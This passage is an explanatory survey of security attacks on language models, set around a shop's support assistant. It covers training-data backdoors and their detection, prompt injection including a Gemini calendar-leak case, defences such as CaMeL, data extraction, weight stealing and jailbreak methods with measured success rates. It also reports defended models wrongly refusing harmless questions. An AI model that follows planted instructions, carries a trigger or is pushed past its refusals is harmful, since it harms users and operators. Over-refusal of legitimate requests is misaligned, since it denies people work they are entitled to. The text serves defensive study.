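In the 2025 study, Souly and colleagues planted a fairly harmless behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. They did run a simpler test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched to German after a trigger. After they fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the share of triggered prompts that produced German fell almost to zero. However, these examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted can't choose examples so well.

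Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, put poisoned models through a much more realistic training process. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training and practice on computing tasks to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's machine. The backdoor was meant to make the agent fetch and run the attacker's program whenever it encountered a file path containing a particular company's name.

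In the largest model, the backdoor survived all of this. On 92.7% of test prompts with the trigger, at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. The figures for the smaller models were 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal performance test would not have revealed the backdoor.

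But the dose was very high. A share of 0.1% means 100 million poisoned tokens, nearly 240 times as many as in the 250 documents of the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents totaling about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in that study. The rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts after the full training process, but this result comes from a single training run. So there is good evidence that a large dose can survive later training, but much weaker evidence for a dose that one person could easily plant.

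Larger models may be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) tested 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from small amounts of harmful data. Hu and colleagues' results suggest the same trend. But in Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept less of the brand bias after fine-tuning. These findings may be compatible if ordinary fine-tuning corrects how a model answers everyday questions but does not change its response to a trigger absent from the fine-tuning data. Nobody has tested both kinds of poison in the same models at realistic sizes.

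### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals

A model's trained refusals are part of θ, which every fine-tuning run changes. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned two models on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and checked whether they still declined harmful requests. Both became substantially less safe, although the drop was smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful material. Training on mathematics problems doesn't reward a model for keeping its refusals, so it can weaken them while improving the model's arithmetic.

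Training on honest tickets could therefore leave the shop with an assistant that is better at handling returns but worse at refusing to write abuse. An attacker can also cause this damage deliberately. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers weakened a model's safety by fine-tuning it on harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in its internal representation. In other experiments, researchers encoded harmful requests and answers so that each training example looked innocent.

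An employee reading through the data would be unlikely to spot either. Testing the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning is more reliable, and it works whether or not anyone meant harm. Adding refusals to the training data may also help. In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with an example of the model refusing a harmful request, and the model kept refusing when the trigger was absent.

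### What detection methods find

A defender can look for poison in the data before training or for its effects in the model afterwards. Filtering the data works against crude poison. Draganov and colleagues tested a filter based on word frequencies and one that used a language model to review the examples, and both caught every poisoned example in a standard attack with a conspicuous trigger word. None of the main filters caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples in the hidden-liking attack, even when the reviewing model was told exactly how the attack worked. But in most of these tests every example in the dataset was poisoned, which requires a lot more control than a shop's customer would have.

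Asking the trained model directly about its preferences worked better. This led a judging model to report a problem in every evaluation of the plainly biased models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. Questioning was much less effective when the bias depended on a trigger.

Finding an unknown trigger is therefore a separate research problem. Microsoft built a scanner that has a suspect model generate text freely, hoping it will reproduce memorised pieces of the poisoned training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested free generation on a backdoor that responded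 to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of the 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the model. A calculation on the weights of two small fine-tuned models correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker adapted to the method by changing where in the weights the backdoor was stored, the method failed in all 16 cases, and the attack still worked perfectly in the eight models with the simplest disguise. A clean scan is therefore little evidence that a model has no backdoor if the attacker may know how the scanner works.

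Detecting a trigger when it is used seems easier, at least in the laboratory. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors that monitor a model's internal activity as it processes an input. For a simple, well-learned trigger, several detectors scored above 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of triggered from normal inputs. Most did worse on a trigger that depended on context. Detecting a trigger also does not remove the planted behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), switching off some internal features that responded reliably to a trigger rarely stopped the behaviour, but switching off others further along the route from trigger to output did suppress it.

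Testers may set off a backdoor by accident if they try something close to its trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted one often worked, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments, similar-looking phrases mostly had no effect. Whether a near match works probably depends on how the attacker trained the model, which a tester has no way of knowing.

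### The shop's tickets

Anyone with an email address can add text to the tickets by writing to the shop's support desk. Fine-tuning usually trains a model to produce the employee's reply given the customer's message, so a customer controls the model's input but not the replies it learns to write.

In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attacker controlled both the prompt and the reply in each poisoned example. A customer controls only the ticket and would have to get suitable replies from honest employees, perhaps by using the same odd phrase in many complaints that really deserve a refund. The customer would probably need more tickets than the 50 to 90 examples that were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A dishonest employee, or someone with an employee's stolen password, could write both the ticket and the reply and would need far fewer examples than the customer.

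A backdoor that led the assistant to call the refund tool would be worth money to the attacker. A bias towards one brand of kettle might be worth something to its manufacturer, but if Draganov and colleagues' finding about shares applies here, creating that bias would require poisoning a large part of the archive. Making the assistant produce gibberish would only sabotage the shop, which would notice quickly unless the gibberish appeared only after a trigger.

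The shop has a few practical ways to look for such things:

- It can search the tickets for phrases that nearly always come with the same outcome, and check whether a few accounts wrote most of them. This could expose an odd phrase but would probably miss an ordinary one, such as a product name.
- It can put the same questions to the original model and the fine-tuned one, including questions about brands and requests that both should refuse. A difference shows what the tickets changed, though not whether anyone intended it.
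- If one group of tickets looks suspicious, it can fine-tune a second copy without them and compare the two.

None of this shows whether the model was already poisoned when the shop downloaded it. The shop may never see the pre-training data, and a model that passes tests when downloaded may still be poisoned. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions research in which fine-tuning itself was the trigger, so the model misbehaved only after its new owner had trained it. The shop should therefore repeat its tests after fine-tuning. It can also limit the damage from a backdoor it never finds. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, because any trigger, however ordinary it looks, must lead to an action to do harm. A cap on refunds would work on the same principle.

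### Why deleting the poison is not enough

Suppose the shop discovers ninety poisoned tickets. Every program still worked as designed. The ticket system stored the messages it received, the training program reduced the prediction error, and the inference server ran f on each input. The backdoor is in the weights θ, so replacing the model with a stub removes it, but moving θ to a server with entirely different code does not. Unlike a model file that runs code when it loads, the poisoned weights contain no commands for a malware scanner to find.

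Because the backdoor is in θ, deleting the tickets does not repair the assistant. The shop can repair it fairly easily by starting again from the downloaded weights and fine-tuning without the ninety tickets. If the poison was in the pre-training data, the developer has to find it among billions of documents and, as Graf and colleagues warn, may have to retrain the model from scratch.

More training on clean data is cheaper, but its results are uncertain. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning by training the model on about 100,000 clean examples, but a backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues survived several stages of clean training. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) concludes that nobody yet knows how to remove learned backdoors effectively from deployed models. Some newer methods weaken backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but an engineer who doesn't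 know the trigger can't test whether the backdoor is gone. The extra training may also weaken the model's refusals.

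## Attacks through inputs and outputs

An attacker who arrives after training and has no access to the server can still send text to the model and read its output, though they can't poison D or edit θ. They can write input that makes the model act for them. They may also find pieces of the training data in the output and, with enough queries, recover part of θ or train an imitation of the model.

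### Why a model can take data for an instruction

*SoK: PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides a model's input into three parts, ⟨s, u, d⟩: the system prompt (s), the user's message (u) and everything else the model reads (d), such as the shop's reviews, web pages and stored memories. The model is supposed to follow instructions in s and u and to treat d only as information.

These parts are separate in the shop's program, but the model receives one sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and developers train the model to give more weight to what follows some of them. Vendors publish rankings for this purpose, in which the developer's hard rules come first, then the system prompt, then the user's message, while tool results and web pages have no authority.

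Inside the model, however, the ranking exists only as a tendency that training has put into θ. The function f computes each new token from all the earlier ones, including the markers, and has no step that checks whether words from a review are allowed to influence a refund. An operating system, by contrast, refuses to open a file for a program that lacks permission, however the request is worded.

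A prompt injection therefore has to outweigh the markers. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by how they do this. Some imitate the format of a system prompt, some give a plausible reason for complying, and others hide the request in an encoding the model can read but a filter can't. Most attempts fail, but an attacker can try again with little effort. In two public competitions, only about 2% of the distinct texts people submitted achieved their goal.

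### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and puts the text in u. A customer might type a message meant to make the shop's assistant ignore its refund policy. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in d, where the model later reads it. A stranger can put the text in a review without ever talking to the assistant, and an honest customer then sets off the attack.

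Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also report that Google found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent that read pages at random would seldom encounter an injection, but an attacker who knows which page an agent will read only needs to plant one there. The shop's assistant, for example, always reads the reviews of the product in question.

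People often confuse injections with jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its aim, obtaining content the model was trained to refuse, and an injection by its means, overriding somebody's instructions. Some attacks are both, but a customer who gets the assistant to recommend a competitor has only injected a prompt. Talking a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden advice is only a jailbreak, because there are no instructions to override.

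Whether a sentence is an injection can depend on the user's request. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That line is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. A filter that checks only the document can't distinguish the two cases. The shop's filters would have similar trouble with a review that reads "Ask for your money back, they pay at once", which is useful advice to shoppers but might also influence the model.

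### The Gemini calendar case

Google's assistant Gemini can read a user's calendar to answer questions about it. *Weaponizing Calendar Invites*, from the security company Miggo, describes how researchers used this access to obtain details of private meetings. They sent the target an ordinary invitation with a few requests in plain English in its description. The requests took effect only when the target asked Gemini whether they were free on a certain day.

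Gemini then loaded the day's events, including the researchers' invitation, and followed the requests in it. It summarised the target's meetings, created a new event with the summary in its description, and told the target that the time was free. In many company calendars, the sender of the invitation could read the summary in the new event. The Hacker News reported the case in January 2026, after Google had dealt with the flaw.

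The calendar accepted the invitation normally, and the tool created an event on behalf of a user who was allowed to create events. No program misread a malformed file or skipped a login. With a stub in place of the model, the invitation would have had no effect. The text also looked harmless, since a busy person might well ask an assistant to summarise Saturday's meetings and put the result in the calendar. Miggo notes that Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but it did not stop this one.

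Miggo describes a demonstration and gives no success rate, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not that it was reliable. The private data leaked through a tool that writes to the calendar, while the visible chat reply revealed nothing. Any field that an agent can write to and an attacker can read may leak data in the same way.

### What parameterised queries fixed

The shop's product search would be open to SQL injection if its code built each database command by joining fixed SQL, the database's language, to whatever a visitor types in the search box. A visitor could then type the character that ends a value to make the rest of their text part of the command.

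A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the search term belongs. The database works out the structure of the command, and the visitor's text arrives separately as the value for the placeholder. The database can only compare that text with product names, whatever it contains, so the programmer doesn't need a list of dangerous phrases.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Engineers had little success recognising malicious input in the two older attacks and solved the problem with structural changes instead. SQL's grammar made this possible by letting a program tell a command from a value, but ordinary language has no such grammar.

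A search term has one narrow purpose, but the shop wants reviews to influence the assistant, since they are its evidence that other kettles leak. A placeholder that kept reviews from affecting the output would make them useless. The shop needs a model in which a review can change the assessment of a kettle and nothing else, and nobody knows how to write that restriction into θ.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests they have similar cures. In his account, a language model does not distinguish data from instructions because it only ever predicts the next token. Developers can mark text as data or train the model to distrust it, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.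 He therefore thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as a program that fails to check whose request it is carrying out, but they can only make a language model's confusion less likely and less harmful. He concludes that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

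This argument is strong for today's models but less certain as a prediction, as David C's wording allows, because someone might yet design a model with a real boundary inside it. Operators still have to protect the models that exist now. He warns that companies adding models to everything could repeat the experience of websites, which went through about a decade of break-ins before safe database queries became normal.

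Blocking known attack phrases is a particularly weak substitute for structure. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 50 tokens is

100,000⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰

Almost all of these are nonsense, but there are still far too many ways to word a request for anyone to list.

### How defences in and around the model hold up

Many defences try to make the model resist planted instructions or to catch them before the model reads them. Their inventors often reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere suspected that the tests were too easy, because most used a fixed list of old attacks or a general method not tailored to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), they tested 12 published defences, some for jailbreaks and some for injections, against attackers who adapted to each one.

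Each automated attack used a program that repeatedly proposed a text, ran it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to propose a better text. One version used the model's gradients, a second trained another language model to write attacks, and a third mutated promising texts, imitating natural selection. The researchers also held a public competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the methods that seemed most likely to work.

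The adaptive attacks succeeded on more than 90% of test cases for most of the 12 defences. Two of the simplest defences are spotlighting, which marks parts of the prompt so that the model can distinguish trusted text from untrusted, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The old tests, which used fixed attacks, made both look much safer than they were. On AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks with planted attacks, the fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded against both defences more than 95% of the time.

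Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker plenty of computing power and many attempts, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. An attacker with a single chance to post a review would do worse. The test collections also differed between defences, so the figures can't be used to decide which defence is best. But the results show that a low score against old attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against new ones.

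Models have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that injections devised by people in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 agents in eight teams that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each target. The researchers switched off Gemini's external defences to test the models alone.

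Unusually, the planted text in their 100 scenarios contained a request for a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording somebody's blood pressure when the agent's task was to book a tutoring session. Because the action was harmless, a model could pass only by detecting that the request came from a source with no authority.

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
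|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker in these results. When Kurakin and colleagues used the weaker Flash models to attack Argon, it resisted for 150 attempts in every scenario. Its apparent safety depended on which model attacked it, so a good score this year may not last. The last three models in the table have open weights, like the shop's, and attacks on them succeeded almost every time.

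The number of attempts matters even against a good model. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the figure after a hundred would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The real figure is lower, presumably because some cases are much harder than others, but it is still far too high for a tool that moves money.

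Training a model to resist attacks can also make it worse at its job. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On one set of questions, an ordinary Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time. After training with a defence called StruQ, it refused 90% of the time. It had apparently learned to treat text later in a prompt as an attack, since the attacks in its training data usually came there. Newer models may not have this flaw, but the shop should check that its model still answers both questions when a customer asks two at once.

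### Enforcing the separation outside the model

Critics of the NCSC's pessimism can reply that the separation can be enforced outside the model, by the ordinary code that decides whether a tool call goes ahead. That code can apply fixed rules whatever the model has read. Narisetty and colleagues connect this with the reference monitor, a 1970s idea for a small program that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. David C himself recommends such safeguards, so the disagreement is mainly about whether they fully solve the problem.

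The best-known design is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. A second model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text, and checks them against the operator's rules before each tool call.

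For the customer with the kettle, the first model might write a program with these steps:

1. Look up the customer's order.
2. Fetch the kettle's reviews.
3. Ask the second model whether several reviews mention leaks, and accept only yes or no.
4. If the answer is yes, refund this order.

A malicious review can change the answer in step 3, but it can't add a second refund or send the money to somebody else, because the program was complete before either model processed the review. This is close to the protection a parameterised query gives, except that the review's author can still influence the one decision the program leaves open.

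Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, with no successful injections of the kind it is designed to stop. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an attack can still succeed when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each one. In their three-agent system, one agent passed a summary containing an attacker's text to the next, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

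In the broader tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with an added channel that carried untrusted values separately between agents. The gap seldom mattered on those tasks, but the guarantee for single agents did not extend to the group. The agents also completed fewer tasks with the added channel, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

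A simpler defence called Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools and arguments to allow. Narisetty and colleagues found that it reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% of test cases. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded in only 2.6%. But with Progent, the agent completed only 27.1% of its tasks, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

This is fairly weak evidence for Progent's strength. The researchers used one small model and one adaptive attack, and the attack's politer wording probably made the agent less willing to obey it. They work for a company that develops agent-security tools, and nobody has peer-reviewed the results. They acknowledge most of these limits.

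*INFUSE* (2026), a collection of tests for indirect injection, supplies contrary evidence. It adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to agents that type commands on a computer, then tested both with five models. Nine of the ten results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence, a finding the paper limits to its own adaptations. The reason may be that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a rule that permits its use still allows an attacker many actions, whereas a refund tool with three arguments is much easier to restrict.

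External rules also have limits that better engineering won't remove. Some tasks require untrusted text to determine what the agent does, as when a user asks it to add any meeting mentioned in an email to the calendar. Rules about actions can't prevent harm that comes from what an assistant says, for example when a planted review makes it tell customers that a dangerous kettle is safe. Separation outside the model is therefore a good defense against the worst injections for an agent with a few narrow tools, but it doesn't make the model's answers trustworthy.

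### Extracting training data

The assistant's replies can reveal text from x or text from θ, and the two kinds of leak need different fixes. If the shop puts a password in the system prompt, the password is in x on every request. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract such secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to withhold the secret eventually failed. When ordinary code checked the replies, no secret leaked in 15,000 attempts. That check works best when the defender knows exactly which words to look for, and keeping the password out of x is safer still.

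Secrets get into the model's parameters during training, because the model can predict the digits of a phone number well only by memorising them. An attacker who can query the model sees only its output, sometimes with the probability of each word. To recover these secrets, the attacker generates a lot of text, picks out passages to which the model assigns unusually high probability, and tries to confirm them against public sources.

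Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). Of the 1,800 suspicious outputs they checked, 604 were verbatim pieces of the training data, some with people's names and contact details. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found that attackers can extract more training data when the model is larger, when a passage occurs many times in the data, and when they supply more of the preceding text.

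*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT had memorised a lot of its training data. Chat models had seemed safer because they are trained to answer questions instead of continuing documents. But when the researchers gave ChatGPT an endlessly repetitive task, it sometimes stopped behaving like an assistant after a while and produced training text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in queries.

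In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models by giving each model a book's opening words and repeatedly asking it to continue. They obtained about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a jailbreak. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. All four models are now much less capable than the best ones. A famous novel appears in many places on the web, so these results probably exaggerate the risk that a model will reproduce a sentence that appeared only once in its training data.

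### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker may want the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of commercial models by sending ordinary queries. In that layer the model turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into one score for each token in its vocabulary:

z = W h

W is a matrix of weights with one row per token and d columns. The list z may contain 50,000 or more scores, but it is always a mixture of the same d columns of W. Once an attacker has collected d independent lists from different prompts, every new list is a combination of those, so the attacker can find d by counting the independent lists. The same calculation gives W up to an unknown change of coordinates, which no output could reveal because (WG)(G⁻¹h) equals Wh for any invertible matrix G.

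The companies' interfaces showed only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, not the full list of scores, but they let customers raise the score of tokens they chose. The researchers raised a few tokens at a time so that their probabilities would appear, then subtracted the amount they had added. They recovered all of W for two older OpenAI models, Ada (d = 1,024) and Babbage (d = 2,048), for less than $20. They also found d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its W would cost less than $2,000.

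The attack recovered one layer and left the rest of θ unknown, so it did not produce a working copy of the model. OpenAI and Google made the attack harder by changing their interfaces. The case is hard to classify because the pattern in the scores comes from the model's mathematics, but the attack read those scores through two convenient features of the interface. Restricting those features required only a change in ordinary code, without any retraining.

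Distillation, which means training an imitation on the model's answers, is harder to prevent because a provider can't withhold the answers it sells. It recovers none of the original weights, but it can reproduce much of the behaviour that made the model valuable. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three other AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The attribution is Anthropic's own. A provider can limit each account's use and look for customers whose questions resemble a training set.

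### The shop's reviews and tickets

Nobody has much reason to copy the shop's assistant, since most of it is free to download. The reviews are a more serious worry. A model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person, according to a rule David C repeats from a discussion between two software developers. This is another reason to remove the refund tool from any run that has read a review.

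The shop could follow this rule by splitting the work. One run, without tools, reads the reviews and returns only the number that mention a leak. Ordinary code then uses that number and the order's age and price to decide whether the customer's order qualifies for a refund. The code never passes the reviews to a run that can issue refunds. Someone could still post twenty false complaints about leaks, but that is review fraud, which shops dealt with long before they used language models.

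The support tickets are at risk because any customer can query a model that was trained on them. An attacker might type the start of a typical ticket to see if the assistant continues it with somebody's real details. A customer who wrote thirty times with the same signature is more exposed than one who wrote once. The attacker can also give the same text to the original open-weight model, and any details that only the shop's version produces probably come from the tickets. If the inference server has no login, the attacker may also get the model's output probabilities, which make the comparison much easier.

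Before fine-tuning, the shop can add made-up addresses to a test copy of the tickets, train a model on that copy, and try to extract the addresses. If this works, real addresses can probably be extracted too. Even if it fails, an attacker with a better method may succeed. The output filter does little to stop leaks through tools because it never reads tool calls. If the refund tool has a reference field that appears on the recipient's bank statement, an injected instruction could put another customer's details there, much as Gemini put private meetings into a calendar event.

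Removing personal details before training avoids most of this. If the assistant needs a customer's history, the shop can keep it in a database and fetch only that customer's tickets after she has logged in. Database code can check who is asking before it releases a record, but once the record is part of θ, everyone who talks to the assistant is querying a model that contains it.

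## Attacks on the safety guardrails

The shop can keep a customer's address out of θ by deleting it from the tickets, but it can't remove the ability to write abuse this way, because the model learned that from the web along with the rest of its English. Guardrails are therefore meant to stop a model from doing something it is able to do.

### Toxic text without an attacker

Early language models could produce toxic text without being attacked. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) split about 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had five models with no safety training, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, continue the first halves. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scored each text from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted continuations scoring 0.5 or more as toxic. In 25 continuations per opening, GPT-3 produced at least one toxic text for 87% of the toxic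 openings and 50% of the harmless ones.

These models produced abusive text without anyone attacking them. Some of the harmless openings that led every model into abuse contained an opening quotation mark, presumably because quoted speech on the web is often rude. Gehman and colleagues also found a lot of offensive text in GPT-2's training data. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs reduced GPT-2's rate of abusive output on harmless openings only from 48% to 43%, since a text can be abusive without using any of those words. More training on non-toxic text brought the rate down to 23%.

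These figures measure accidents, so they understate the risk from deliberate attacks. If one opening in 10,000 leads to abuse, ordinary users will rarely come across it, but an attacker has to find it only once and can then tell everyone else.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get a response to a request P, which the model has learned to refuse, by sending a modified version, P′. The attack succeeds if the response is on topic for P and fails if the model refuses. Any other response is classed as unclear, such as a recipe for bath bombs when the attacker asked about bombs. This definition assumes that the attacker wants something in particular, so it excludes people who typed half-sentences into GPT-3 with no particular goal.

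### Why trained refusals fail

Developers train a model on examples of refusals, which makes it likely to refuse inputs similar to those in the examples. They also have people or other models compare its answers, and reward it for refusing. But a refusal is a sequence of tokens, so anything that makes the first few less likely makes the whole refusal less likely.

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two causes, one of which they call competing objectives. Training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, but also for continuing text plausibly and following instructions. An attacker can write a request in which refusing conflicts with those other rewards. For instance, the attacker asks for an answer that opens with agreeable words. The model produces them because they are harmless, and a refusal would then be a very odd continuation. When the researchers asked for a neutral greeting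 instead, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers many languages, encodings and file formats that hardly appear among the refusal examples. A model may have learned to read a request in one of these forms without learning to refuse it.

Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the requests tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They also succeeded on all 32 requests in a set taken from safety tests that the developers had used to improve those models. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because size does not resolve a conflict between the things that training rewards and may widen the gap between what a model can read and what its safety training covers. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

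### What still works in 2026

Both models in that experiment are long out of date. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three recent Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, including requests for hate speech and harassment. An open-weight model with its refusals removed acted as the attacker and could see only the target's replies. Five judging models from different vendors then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four rated the reply harmful.

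| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: grow many versions of a prompt and keep the promising ones | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting in response to refusals | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings, split words and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

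The figures are shares of attempts, but one attempt at tree search can involve many prompts.

The fixed disguises, which include much of what worked in 2023, now almost never succeed. Among them are role-play, which exploits competing objectives, and encodings, which exploit mismatched generalisation. Developers seem to have trained models to resist the known examples of both. Most attacks that still succeed come from an attacker that rewrites its request in response to refusals, and one or two rewrites were usually enough.

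Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. Plain persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on its predecessor, and one of the three categories in which Fable 5.1 did worst included hate speech and harassment. However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Tree search had a low success rate against Fable 5, but the model did not reply to 44% of attempts. Among attempts that got a reply, the attack worked about as often on Fable 5 (9.7%) as on Opus 4.8 (10.1%).

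Other developers' models vary a great deal in how well they resist attacks. In *Cooking Up Risks*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of them with requests for help in making food dangerous, disguised in eight ways. The average success rate was 25.51%, rising to 60.59% when only the most effective attack against each model is counted. One attack succeeded 91.24% of the time against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 8.62% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, so a tester who used only that attack could have concluded that guardrails are weak or strong, depending on the model tested.

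Luo and colleagues suspect that safety training concentrates on subjects such as hate speech and malware and leaves out food. That would be mismatched generalisation by subject instead of format. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not run the same attacks on hate speech for comparison.

Wei and colleagues' argument about model size has held up fairly well. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eleven jailbreak methods on twelve Llama and GPT models and found that attacks succeed less often on newer ones. Small models sometimes looked safer than large ones, but only because they couldn't follow the attack's complicated instructions and gave irrelevant answers. They may lose this protection as they improve.

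Models can also refuse harmless requests. Li and colleagues studied defences against prompt injection and found that defended models refused the second of two harmless questions. They also found that a single word common in attack data, such as "override", raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%. The same problem probably affects trained refusals in general, because the training teaches a model what attacks usually look like, which is only loosely connected with whether a request is harmful.

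### Asking again

Because a model picks its words partly at random, it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The formula for repeated injection attempts applies here too. If each independent attempt succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.0066 ≈ 99.3%

A guardrail that blocks 99% of attempts will almost certainly fail at least once against someone who makes 500 attempts in an afternoon, if each attempt has the same 1% chance of success regardless of the others. Real attempts can be more or less successful than this. The 1% may be an average over requests, where one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. Someone who wants one of the rest will then fail all 500 times. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this calculation predicts, while a provider that closes accounts after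 ten refusals will cut the attempts short.

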